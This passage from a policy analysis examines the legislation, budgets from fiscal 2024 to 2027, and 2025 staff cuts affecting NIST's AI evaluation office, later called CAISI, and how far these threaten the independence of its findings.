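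The bill probably failed more because people opposed an office associated with Biden than because of any dispute over what the office should do. Nobody close to the negotiations has published a full account, so it is hard to say how much Cruz's objection mattered and how much his colleagues had lost interest because of the election. Yet within six months, a Republican administration had decided to keep the office.

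### The 2026 version

Young had promised in December 2024 to try again, and said he would be "happy to call it something else". On February 26, 2026, he and Cantwell reintroduced the bill as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), with one other senator from each party. The office was now the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation". According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the office.

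Most of the 2026 bill's text comes from the 2024 substitute. NIST would again have 90 days to set up the center under a new section 22B, with the same mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The rules on confidentiality, the consortium and enforcement barely change. The bill again has no clause on appointing the center's director and sets no sum for its work. It would raise the cap on critical technical experts to 30, as the earlier bill would have.

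The sponsors dropped two parts of the 2024 text, the nonprofit foundation for NIST and Cruz's directive on race, sex and disparate impacts. The directive had less purpose once a president who agreed with Cruz was in office. Without it, the bill would not stop the center from recommending tests for bias.

They also added ten functions to the existing seven. Some fit the evaluator's work on national security well. The center would examine safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It would help other agencies run their own evaluations. Other additions have little to do with testing models:

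- a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, drawn up with the Secretary of Labor
- weaknesses in the supply chain for chips and other hardware
- ways for the government to use AI against fraud

S. 3952 would make these functions statutory but provide no money for them. An office with a small budget can't do seventeen things properly, and a superior who wanted fewer model tests could tell the staff to work on the list of occupations and still be carrying out the law. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, includes one from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. The group's statement praises the bill but complains about NIST's lack of resources, which S. 3952 would not directly address.

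The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a legislative tracking page, still listed it only as introduced in September 2026. The center's supporters in the House had by then turned to a separate bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

The name in S. 3952 is already out of date, since the administration now calls the office CAISSI. If Congress passed the bill as written, the law would require a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, and the administration would need an amendment to keep calling the statutory office CAISSI.

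### A finding the Secretary disliked

None of the four texts would have stopped the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American AI abroad, from keeping the evaluator's findings quiet. For example, the Secretary could have withheld a finding from pre-release tests that an American company's model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares the texts' main provisions, using the House bill as introduced.

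| | S. 4178, April 2024 | S. 4178, as reported | H.R. 9497 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the office | NIST director appoints | Not specified | NIST director or designee | Not specified |
| Removal protection | None | None | None | None |
| Money for the office | No sum | No sum | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | No sum |
| Release of test results | Optional | Optional, aggregated and deidentified | No provision | Optional, aggregated and deidentified |
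| Way to report interference | None | None | Confidential and anonymous | None |

Under S. 3952, as under the 2024 substitute, the director of NIST, a subordinate of the Secretary of Commerce, decides whether to release information. The bill does not forbid the Secretary to order a delay or a rewrite. NIST would have to send Congress reports on the consortium's contributions and on the testing facilities shared with the Energy Department, but neither report would have to include any evaluation results.

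The bill could make such a finding harder to publish than it is today. It expressly permits the release of aggregated information that does not identify its source, but a conclusion about one named model is not aggregated and does identify its source. The bill doesn't clearly prohibit other publications, and it would not affect tests of models that anyone can download. But a cautious government lawyer could well advise against publishing a result that drew on material the company had marked confidential. Journalists could not get that material through the Freedom of Information Act either. The company, as well as the Secretary, would then have a way to keep the finding private.

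However, one provision allows only the company and the center to have access to the confidential material, which on a plain reading excludes the Secretary's own staff. That might make it harder for political appointees to dispute the technical details of a test, but they could still learn its conclusion and order the center to shelve it.

Either Senate version would have prevented the Secretary from closing the office, the most drastic response to an unwelcome result. Scientists may report more freely if they know their findings can't lead to closure. But the Secretary would have kept control of the office's staff and money, and a nearly empty center would probably satisfy a law that required NIST only to establish one.

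H.R. 9497 came closest to protecting the finding itself. Its scientific integrity clause required the Under Secretary to ensure that the center followed policies under section 1009 of the America COMPETES Act, a 2007 law that calls for principles to prevent the suppression or distortion of federal scientists' research. Staff, outside researchers and members of the public could have reported violations confidentially and anonymously, so a scientist ordered to soften the conclusion about the biological weapon could have complained. However, the Under Secretary would have been responsible for enforcing the policy while also running the center or choosing the person who did, and answered to the Secretary.

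## The $10 million budget, fiscal years 2024 to 2027

Congress has agreed on a sum for the evaluator twice, for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Both times the sum was "up to" $10 million, and negotiators wrote it into the explanatory statement instead of the appropriations act. The table shows the amounts from the President's request to the final law. Where there is no figure for the evaluator, it gives a broader one for NIST.

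| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted | Where the enacted figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None; the institute did not exist yet | None | None | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all of NIST's AI work | $83.5 million less for NIST than requested | NIST's full request | No separate figure | None; full-year continuing resolution |
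| 2026 | $707.2 million for NIST's research account | $1.28 billion for all of NIST (subcommittee) | $6 million | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for AI | Explanatory statement |
| 2027 | $27 million | $1.3 billion for all of NIST | Draft bill released November 12, 2026 | Not settled; continuing resolution to December 11 | None yet |

### A down payment in 2024, a freeze in 2025

The institute opened a month into fiscal 2024, too late for that year's budget request, so four senators asked the appropriators directly for $10 million in a letter dated January 5 (Office of Senator Young, 2024). They expected NIST to spend it on experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, a joint research center on testing methods, and the consortium of outside organizations.

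The four senators got the full $10 million in March, though only as a maximum. Schumer's announcement, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*, described it as "a down payment". The senators called it "initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Nobody presented it as the cost of running a national testing office. NIST also had to find the money in a year when its overall budget fell by more than 10 percent, according to Robusto's memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*.

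The Biden administration asked for much more in fiscal 2025. In testimony to Congress in May 2024, NIST's director, Locascio (2024), requested $1.5 billion for the agency, partly to "meet the national need for AI research, testing, and standards". The request included an additional $47.7 million for AI work across NIST. More than 90 groups supported it, Robusto writes, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. Senate appropriators agreed to fund NIST's request in full, but House appropriators proposed $83.5 million less for the agency.

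Neither bill became law. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, and NIST's laboratory funding stayed at its 2024 level of $857.2 million, according to budget slides that Gates and Szakal presented in March 2026. As is usual with such resolutions, Congress gave no instructions about the evaluator's money. A new administration renamed the office that same year.

NIST did not use all its AI money in fiscal year 2025. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51.0 million in appropriations for the AI program that year but only $38.2 million in obligations, or legal commitments to spend. The evaluator is only one part of that program, and NIST doesn't break the total down further. The unspent money remained available in 2026, when NIST planned to commit $70.0 million against $56.0 million in new AI funding. The program had 81 positions in 2025 but the equivalent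 of only 67 full-time employees, so vacancies probably explain some of the underspending, and more money would not have helped much that year unless NIST had been able to hire.

### Ten million dollars within fifty-five

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget to $831.9 million (NIST, 2025). The request included $707.2 million for the research account that pays for the evaluator, about $150 million less than in 2025. A House subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed $1.28 billion for the agency, MeriTalk reported.

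The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $6 million for CAISI in *Senate Report 119-44*, in addition to the 2024 level of funding for NIST's basic AI research. The committee also told NIST to give priority to testing for abilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", to assess advanced models from China and other adversaries, and to publish regular unclassified assessments. It encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release. CAISI would have had $4 million less than the evaluator had in 2024, and more tasks.

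The final agreement restored the evaluator's maximum of $10 million and set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the agreement as a rejection of the administration's cuts, with $1.847 billion for NIST. But $663 million of that was for projects, mostly outside the agency, that individual members of Congress had requested. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by about $13 million, to $843.9 million. The evaluator's maximum is about 1.2 percent of that amount.

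NIST's documents give a base budget of $11 million for the evaluator and $56 million for the AI program. The AI program's budget is consistent with the minimum in Congress's instruction. The evaluator's is a little above the maximum, perhaps because NIST assigns the office some money from elsewhere in its AI program.

### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the administration proposed more than doubling the evaluator's budget, from $11 million to $27 million. This was the only program increase in NIST's request, which would have cut the agency's total to $853.9 million. The request would have cut quantum science by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million.

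The new money would pay for 34 positions. About $11 million would go to rapidly testing American and foreign models for capabilities, weaknesses and national security threats. The other $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

This request has been reported as both $27 million and $28 million. June slides by Gates and Szakal show CAISI growing by $17 million, to $28 million. According to a House Science Committee hearing paper, $16.053 million of that increase is for expanding CAISI and $947,000 is an adjustment to the base of the whole AI program, so the request for CAISI itself is $27 million.

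That April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a sum. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the President had requested. If that figure became law, NIST could expand CAISI only by cutting other laboratory work more than the administration had proposed.

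The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. The text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), is marked as a draft for a future committee vote. In the accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST, along with quantum science and other fields.

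In early December the government was still running on a continuing resolution due to expire on December 11. Funding levels and any protective language were still being negotiated, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an article by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which advocates for research funding. Until Congress settles the funding, the evaluator can't count on any of the additional $16 million. Another full-year resolution could leave it near $10 million for a fourth year.

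### The Technology Modernization Fund

Some accounts give the evaluator's budget as about $15 million because the office has also had temporary money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, describes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The General Services Administration runs this fund to help other agencies improve their technology. IFP adds half of the loan, $5 million, to the 2026 appropriation of $10 million.

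The $15 million is therefore an estimate of one year's resources. The loan also had a narrower purpose than the appropriation. According to IFP, NIST was to use it for evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards, and best practices to help federal agencies adopt AI safely. The loan predates both the AI Action Plan and the renaming to CAISI, but IFP counts it because the work overlaps with the plan's recommendations.

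The payments may have been uneven. NIST's financing tables list a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025 and no expected transfer in 2026. The money probably came from the fund, although the tables do not mention the fund by name. If so, the evaluator may have had less than $15 million in new money in 2026, plus anything left over from 2025.

Agencies normally agree to repay the fund over several years, although the fund has let some repay only part of an award. IFP calls the award a loan, which implies that NIST owes at least part of it. NIST's tables show no transfers out of its research account in 2025, 2026 or 2027, so it may not have planned to repay anything before 2028, unless it counts repayments as ordinary spending. Repaying the whole award would cost as much as the evaluator's appropriation for a year.

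### How many people $10 million pays for

NIST's budget tables can be used to estimate how many staff the appropriation could support. The AI program belongs to a group of programs on critical and emerging technologies. NIST expected that group to employ the equivalent of 343 full-time staff in 2026, at a cost of about $81.5 million, with $59.8 million for pay and $21.8 million for benefits.

- $81.5 million ÷ 343 = about $238,000 per employee
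- $10 million ÷ $238,000 = about 42 employees

Employing 42 people would use up the whole appropriation, leaving nothing for computing time, software, equipment or outside expertise. An evaluator needs all of these, so the office can afford far fewer staff.

A more realistic estimate is that the office could afford about 16 people on $10 million, if it divided the money the way NIST plans to divide the $16.1 million increase for 2027. That increase would pay for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year, because the 34 positions would take time to fill. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, other services, equipment and communications.

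Most of the new scientists and engineers, including the specialists in offensive hacking, would earn either $143,913 or $169,279 a year, far less than AI companies pay.

### The Action Plan's tasks and what they would cost

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI far more work than an office of 16 or even 42 people could do well. IFP combined the plan's assignments with those in Lutnick's announcement of the new center, sorted them into four groups, and estimated the annual cost of doing each group in full:

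- **Expertise in government, $3.5 million.** CAISI would recruit leading researchers, run hackathons and work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI systems easier to understand, control and protect from attack.
- **Evaluations and standards, $24.6 million.** CAISI would build tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons and hidden backdoors in foreign models, and write standards for matters such as secure data centers.
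- **Monitoring and testing, $13.7 million.** CAISI would run those tests on new models, follow the use of AI abroad, and help set up a center where banks, utilities and other infrastructure operators could share information about AI-enabled attacks.
- **Sharing findings, $10.2 million.** CAISI would distribute its results, represent the United States in international standards bodies and coordinate with industry.

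These sums add up to $52 million. Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. IFP interviewed people at leading evaluation organizations to estimate how many staff each task needed, and compared the results with staffing at similar institutions, including Britain's. It assumed that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, starting from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. It added 10 percent to the staff costs for other overhead, then 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing.

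The estimate is reasonable but rough. IFP acknowledges that using the same salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates that of senior researchers. The estimate includes less than $6 million for computing, which could be too low for an office that repeatedly tests many advanced models. IFP also describes the total as "at least" $84 million in its summary but "up to" $84 million in its appendix. IFP signed the April letter asking Congress for more money, so it has a position in the debate.

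IFP also estimates that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million, which is closer to the choices Congress has. That office would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but leave many secondary tasks undone. The administration's $27 million request would pay for roughly this version, but the current budget would not, even with the temporary loan.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the House's 2024 bill, has said the office needs nearly $100 million. His newer bill advanced in the House Science Committee in June 2026, but members put off changes to the center's funding level, according to Roll Call. The two estimates of this size confirm each other only if they were made independently, but Obernolte's shows that a senior Republican on the issue also sees a need for a much larger budget.

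The Action Plan tells agencies what they "should" do and is not legally binding, as IFP notes, so the administration can leave much of the list undone without breaking any law. CAISI's leaders therefore have to choose among the tasks, and the Commerce Department can influence that choice. On a $10 million budget, CAISI may have to test fewer American models if it works to put American AI first in international standards bodies.

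### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, reported in 2025 that it had a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) a year. That is nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation and about six times CAISI's budget with the temporary loan included. The institute also reported more than 100 technical staff, while NIST expected its entire AI program, which includes CAISI, to employ the equivalent of 82 people in 2026.

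IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, more than 50 times CAISI's $15 million, to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That figure looks too high. Federal spending is only about four times all British public spending, and four times Britain's $88 million is about $350 million. IFP may have used a more recent British budget or a narrower measure of government spending.

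Comparing the institutes' budgets in dollars is more useful than scaling them to each government's budget. The cost of testing depends on the number of models and the difficulty of the tests, and both institutes examine many of the same companies' products. A government with four times the budget doesn't need to spend four times as much to test the same model. By the dollar comparison, the US evaluator would need several times its present budget to do what its British counterpart does, but far less than $850 million.

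Ministers set up Britain's institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without an act of Parliament, and a later government could shrink it. Stronger legal protection therefore does not explain its larger budget.

### Money and independent judgment

The small budget most clearly limits how much the evaluator can do. In its 2027 submission, NIST forecast that the office would publish four reports on frontier models that year without the increase and eight with it. By 2029 the figures would be five and twelve. These targets come from a budget request, so NIST had a reason to make the difference look large. But they imply that many important models would get no published report at current funding.

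A tight budget can also affect what each test finds. IFP says a model's performance increasingly depends on the tools and instructions it is given, so evaluators have to experiment to find out the most it can do. They may also need to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was faulty. An office that can't afford this work will tend to miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. Its mistakes will therefore mostly make models look less dangerous than they are, even if nobody at the Commerce Department interferes.

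Political control of the money could influence the evaluator more directly. Its director has to request funds every year through the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, and an unwelcome report could come out while the Secretary is considering the next request. The department could also keep spending on the evaluator well below the "up to" amount. No public evidence shows that Commerce has cut, delayed or threatened the evaluator's money because of a finding. The 2025 underspending does not show this, because it covered the whole AI program and coincided with a staff shortage.

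Officials could also apply pressure through the review of spending plans. Congress enacted the 2026 appropriation on January 23, so NIST's plan was due around March 9. Gates and Szakal labeled it "under Executive Branch review" on March 27 and again in their slides of June 16. The plan may have still been waiting for approval almost five months after the act became law. However, the label is part of a timeline of the budget year, so it may only mark when the review normally takes place. Nothing in the slides suggests that anyone held up the plan because of the evaluator.

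The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress about agencies delaying, redirecting or failing to spend science money. In response, the Senate's 2027 drafts would add or strengthen requirements for reporting and notice, including on spending plans. These would make it easier to notice if Commerce withheld the evaluator's money, provided that the spending plan listed the evaluator separately.

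The 2027 request offers more money on terms that could affect the evaluator's judgment. The $5 million for research and published evaluations is meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". An evaluator can measure whether a model refuses to discuss certain political subjects or repeats a foreign government's claims. Measuring whether a model reflects American values is much harder, and the officials who approve the budget have their own views about what those values are. If Congress provides the money on these terms, staff could feel pressure to find fault with Chinese models and go easier on American ones. Congress has not yet funded the request, so it has not had this effect.

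NIST also said in the submission that it would follow new government-wide guidance on grants. The guidance bars the use of federal funds to publish research results unless a statute specifically requires publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. It appears to be aimed at outside researchers who receive grants, not at the evaluator's own reports. But if the evaluator paid a university to study a model's dangers, the researchers might need government approval to publish the results with that money.

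IFP suggests that Commerce could fund the evaluator by moving money from other NIST work, drawing on a departmental fund for one-time expenses, or letting other agencies pay for tests. It also supports a nonprofit foundation for NIST, like the one in the Senate's 2024 substitute. The first two options would leave Commerce in control. If several agencies paid for tests, the evaluator could better withstand a cut by any one of them, but those agencies would choose many of the tests.

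## The 2025 workforce cuts at NIST

In early 2025, the US AI Safety Institute had more than two dozen employees, split between Washington and San Francisco. The Commerce Department's 2024 release *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named much of the senior team. The team included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety; Adam Russell, the chief vision officer; Mark Latonero, who handled international work; and Mara Campbell, who temporarily ran operations. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

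Neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head when the cuts began. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director since February 2024, announced on February 5, 2025, that she was leaving. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order about two weeks earlier, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that his plans for the institute were unclear, though Kelly wrote that its future was "bright". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

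### The plan to dismiss 497 people

On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the program that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees at the time, Meyer wrote, so the plan would have removed about 15 percent of them.

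The institute's staff still had their jobs when Axios described it as "gutted". The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but officials had not decided how many people to dismiss. It said the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

The plan targeted probationary employees. The institute had named its first director only a year earlier, so almost anyone it had hired from outside government was still on probation. The CHIPS offices were also vulnerable because they had hired quickly after Congress created their program in 2022.

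Observers could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or dismissing the people who were easiest to dismiss, and Axios raised both possibilities. Vice President JD Vance had just told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", which fits the first explanation. The treatment of the CHIPS staff doesn't settle the matter, because Trump also disliked that program and soon afterwards vowed to dismantle the law behind it. But the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, including at agencies that had nothing to do with AI or chips, so the second explanation is more likely.

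### The 73 dismissals and the courts

On March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about one-seventh of the number in the February plan. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) gave that figure, citing unnamed sources. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) put it at more than 70. The number is well supported, but it did not come from an official count.

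Forty-two of the 73 people dismissed worked in the CHIPS offices. Axios also reported that the dismissals included no technical staff. If so, the institute's researchers were not dismissed in this round, but the other 31 people could have included some of its administrative staff.

It is unclear why the number fell so far. Democrats on the House Science Committee had written to Commerce to object, and the courts had begun to rule against the dismissals elsewhere. AIP (2025), the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, reported that week that the administration might still go ahead with the larger plan.

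In one of those rulings, shortly before the NIST dismissals, a federal court in California held that the Office of Personnel Management had no authority to order other agencies to fire their employees. The ruling covered several named agencies but not Commerce. The personnel office then revised its guidance to state that it was not requiring dismissals, and the National Science Foundation began to reinstate employees. Commerce still went ahead with the NIST dismissals. A dismissed NIST employee complained that the agency "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it", Nextgov reported.

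The ruling concerned orders from outside an agency. Whether a department can lawfully decide for itself to dismiss its probationary employees is a different legal question. That question matters for the evaluator because its staff are most exposed to decisions by their own parent department.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that a court eventually ruled the mass probationary firings illegal but did not require agencies to reinstate many of the people they had dismissed. Some employees lost their jobs, got them back and lost them again. Others spent months on leave after reinstatement, and a few returned to work only in December. The early ruling did not stop the dismissal of NIST's 73 employees, and it is uncertain how many of them returned, because Zhang describes federal science agencies in general.

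Litigation had a clearer effect in the autumn. During the government shutdown in October 2025, Commerce sent layoff notices to fewer than 40 people at NIST, according to *Scoop* (2025), an Axios article about the AI Action Plan. They worked on a program that helps small manufacturers and on the Baldrige program, which promotes business competitiveness. Neither program tests AI models, and the President's budget had proposed eliminating both. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs, and Congress then barred them until February 13, 2026, in a stopgap funding law. Federal personnel data show no completed layoffs of this kind at NIST in 2025.

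### How NIST lost more than 700 people

The dismissals were only a small part of NIST's losses. More than 700 people left in 2025, Zhang reports, and only about 80 of them used the deferred resignation program. Under that program, the administration offered to keep paying employees their full salaries until September 30 if they agreed to resign, or until the end of the year if they could retire by then. More than 150,000 people across the government accepted, according to *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, a critical study by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank. Agencies could also use older powers to offer buyouts and early retirement.

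NIST also offered early retirement. One researcher in its Computer Security Division declined and told Fierce Electronics that those who remained "will just do less". The division's head, Matthew Scholl, left, as did the leaders of two of its groups. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the division was standardizing encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so NIST was losing senior people from work that the administration considered important.

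NIST could replace few of the employees who left. Trump froze federal hiring on his first day in office, and the freeze had no end date when Zhang wrote in February 2026. The White House also told agencies to plan to hire no more than one person for every four who left, AIP reported. At each of the main science agencies, employees hired in 2025 made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce.

By the end of the year, NIST's staff had shrunk by 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the federal civilian workforce. A 17 percent reduction from the earlier figure of 3,400 leaves about 2,800 people. Subtracting 700 departures instead gives 2,700, not counting new hires.

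The Information Technology Laboratory, which also works on AI, lost a larger share of its staff. Its director, Kevin Stine, said in early 2026 that it had 289 people after losing about 89, or nearly a quarter. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that the office that checks commercial encryption products for government use had cut its backlog to about six months. The office's manager said it had done so "in spite of the loss" and would be much further ahead had it not lost staff.

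There appears to be no public count of how many people the evaluator itself lost. Kelly left and Christiano stayed. In November 2026, the Associated Press wrote in the story carried by ABC News that the center "has experienced departures", but gave no number or dates. The figures of 73 and 700 cover all of NIST and don't show the evaluator's share.

Budget documents suggest that NIST at least planned to protect its AI work. According to NIST, positions in the research account that funds the evaluator fell from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while positions in the AI program rose from 81 to 93. Stine said that NIST would put emerging technologies and the administration's priorities first when it divided up what remained. But a budgeted position can be vacant, and the AI program is larger than the evaluator.

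| | Before the cuts | Early 2026 | Limits of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NIST staff | About 3,400 | About 2,700 to 2,800 | Later figure calculated from reported losses |
| Information Technology Laboratory | About 378 | 289 | Earlier figure calculated from reported losses |
| NIST's AI program | 81 positions | 93 positions | Includes vacancies and work outside the evaluator |
| The evaluator | More than two dozen people | No published count | Departures reported without a number |

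### Objections and official reasons

Most public criticism was about the February plan, before anyone knew the March dismissals would be much smaller. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to detect nuclear and biological risks from AI, and that the savings would be "trivial". He was right about the savings, since the institute's whole budget was at most $10 million. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China".

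Jim Secreto, who had been deputy chief of staff to Commerce Secretary Raimondo, told Axios that even a Secretary who wanted a new policy would be better off keeping nonpartisan technical staff to carry it out. Another former Commerce official warned that the government would no longer know what the most powerful models could do. The Trump administration's later decisions support Secreto's argument. Within months the administration gave the office many tasks, and by 2026 it was asking Congress for money to hire 34 more people.

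Technology trade groups also raised concerns after the March dismissals, Broadband Breakfast reported. Twenty-one Democratic lawmakers asked Lutnick on April 2 to halt further cuts. *Cutting NIST's Workforce Threatens American Tech Innovation and Leadership* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argued that losing researchers would help America's rivals. Many of these critics stressed competition and security more than safety, perhaps because the new administration was most likely to accept those arguments.

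The administration said little about NIST in particular. NIST did not respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg or from Meyer at Fortune, and Commerce did not respond to Fortune either. Officials at other agencies gave general reasons for shrinking the workforce. According to Michigan Public (2025), the Department of Veterans Affairs said that dismissing more than 1,000 people would save over $98 million a year, which it would redirect to other uses. The National Science Foundation told Scientific American that it was complying with the President's order on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team.

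Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said he wanted government employees to be "traumatically affected" so that they would leave their jobs, according to Eos. Lutnick, by contrast, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing in January 2025 and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge". He could hold that view and still carry out a government-wide policy that affected NIST.

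### Recruiting after the cuts

Before 2025, the government had been trying to hire more people with AI skills. The Biden administration reported hiring 250 AI specialists by October 2024 and planned to add more than 500 technology experts over the following year. Lawfare warned in early 2025 that the planned cuts at NIST endangered this effort. People who had recently left companies for government jobs were among the easiest to dismiss, and their former colleagues in industry could see what happened to them. Axios noted that dismissed workers might not want to return because their skills were in demand in the private sector.

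CAISI was recruiting again by late 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to help carry out the AI Action Plan through federal jobs, guest research posts or work with nonprofits. In December, despite the general hiring freeze, it advertised for a research scientist to design tests of AI systems in real-world use. The job was in Washington or San Francisco and open only to US citizens. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed the salary as $120,579 to $195,200.

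IFP argues that the center needs to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the top of that range to compete with industry, which requires special hiring powers. NIST's authority to appoint critical technical experts is one such power, but it covers few people. IFP also suggests temporarily borrowing staff from universities and other agencies, but says this would not be enough even for a limited version of the center. Borrowed staff might be bolder because they would have a job to return to if Commerce disliked their results, but they would also have another employer to please.

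Low pay has not kept all the best people away. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Christiano. Someone who gives up a much higher salary to work there presumably values other things, such as early access to new models, influence on policy or the chance to publish. If the government makes the job less secure or the work less public, it removes part of what it offers in place of higher pay.

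By autumn, recruitment had stopped. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams:

- agent security, which studies how attackers can hijack AI systems that act on their own
- applied systems, which measures AI in real-world use
- chemistry and biology
- cyber, which tests models' hacking abilities
- frontier assessment, which works with companies on tests before release
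- partnerships, which manages the agreements with those companies

None of the six teams was hiring, although the applied systems team still accepted visiting researchers through a National Academies program. NIST did not explain why, but a lack of money is a likely reason, because Congress had not approved the extra positions and the fiscal year ended that day.

The best available evidence on the office's size in late 2026 is indirect. Transformer reported in July that Britain's institute had more than three times as many staff, and the Associated Press called the American office "tiny" in November. NIST's 93 AI positions are a rough upper limit, since they cover all of NIST's AI work. The office probably had a few dozen employees, perhaps at least as many as in early 2025, but it had many more tasks and more companies to work with.

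### Job security and independent judgment

In 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that she liked having the institute inside NIST because its staff were career employees, "not at the whims of whoever is in power". The 2025 cuts exposed a weakness in that argument, because most of the institute's staff were still on probation. Those who have since finished probation are harder to dismiss, but a large share of the staff could again be on probation if the office expands.

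Nothing about the cuts suggests that they were a response to the institute's findings. No result published by the institute set off the dismissals, the plan covered hundreds of NIST employees who did not test AI, and other agencies were also cutting staff. Musk had a possible conflict of interest, because he led the cost-cutting effort while owning xAI, a developer whose models the institute might test. But the breadth of the cuts makes it unlikely that he or anyone else designed them to weaken one small office.

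Cuts made for unrelated reasons could still affect how staff behave. Hundreds of people, the difference between 497 and 73, kept their jobs because officials changed their minds or decided to spare them, not because a rule protected them. A scientist in that position could reasonably conclude that it was safer to avoid angering the department.

The official explanation for a dismissal may not show the real reason either. An Energy Department official told Michigan Public that the personnel office had suggested a template citing "performance reasons", which the department removed because many of the employees had performed well. If a department can use such wording for people who did good work, it could also use it to dismiss someone over an unwelcome test result, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

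Evidence that the cuts made staff fearful comes mostly from other parts of government. In Axios' *Cuts drain federal government of technical expertise* (2025), a NASA employee said that everyone was waiting for "the other shoe" to drop and that the uncertainty had already driven people away. In mid-2025, many federal workers described morale as low, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Cleared to Lay Off Workers, Some Federal Agencies Find Many Already Left*. These accounts show that the cuts frightened people and made some leave, but they do not show that anyone changed a scientific result.

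The closest evidence from the evaluator dates from November 2026, when two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for the center's current staff. By then, the White House had removed one of the center's directors after a few days, which gave staff a more immediate reason to worry than the 2025 dismissals.

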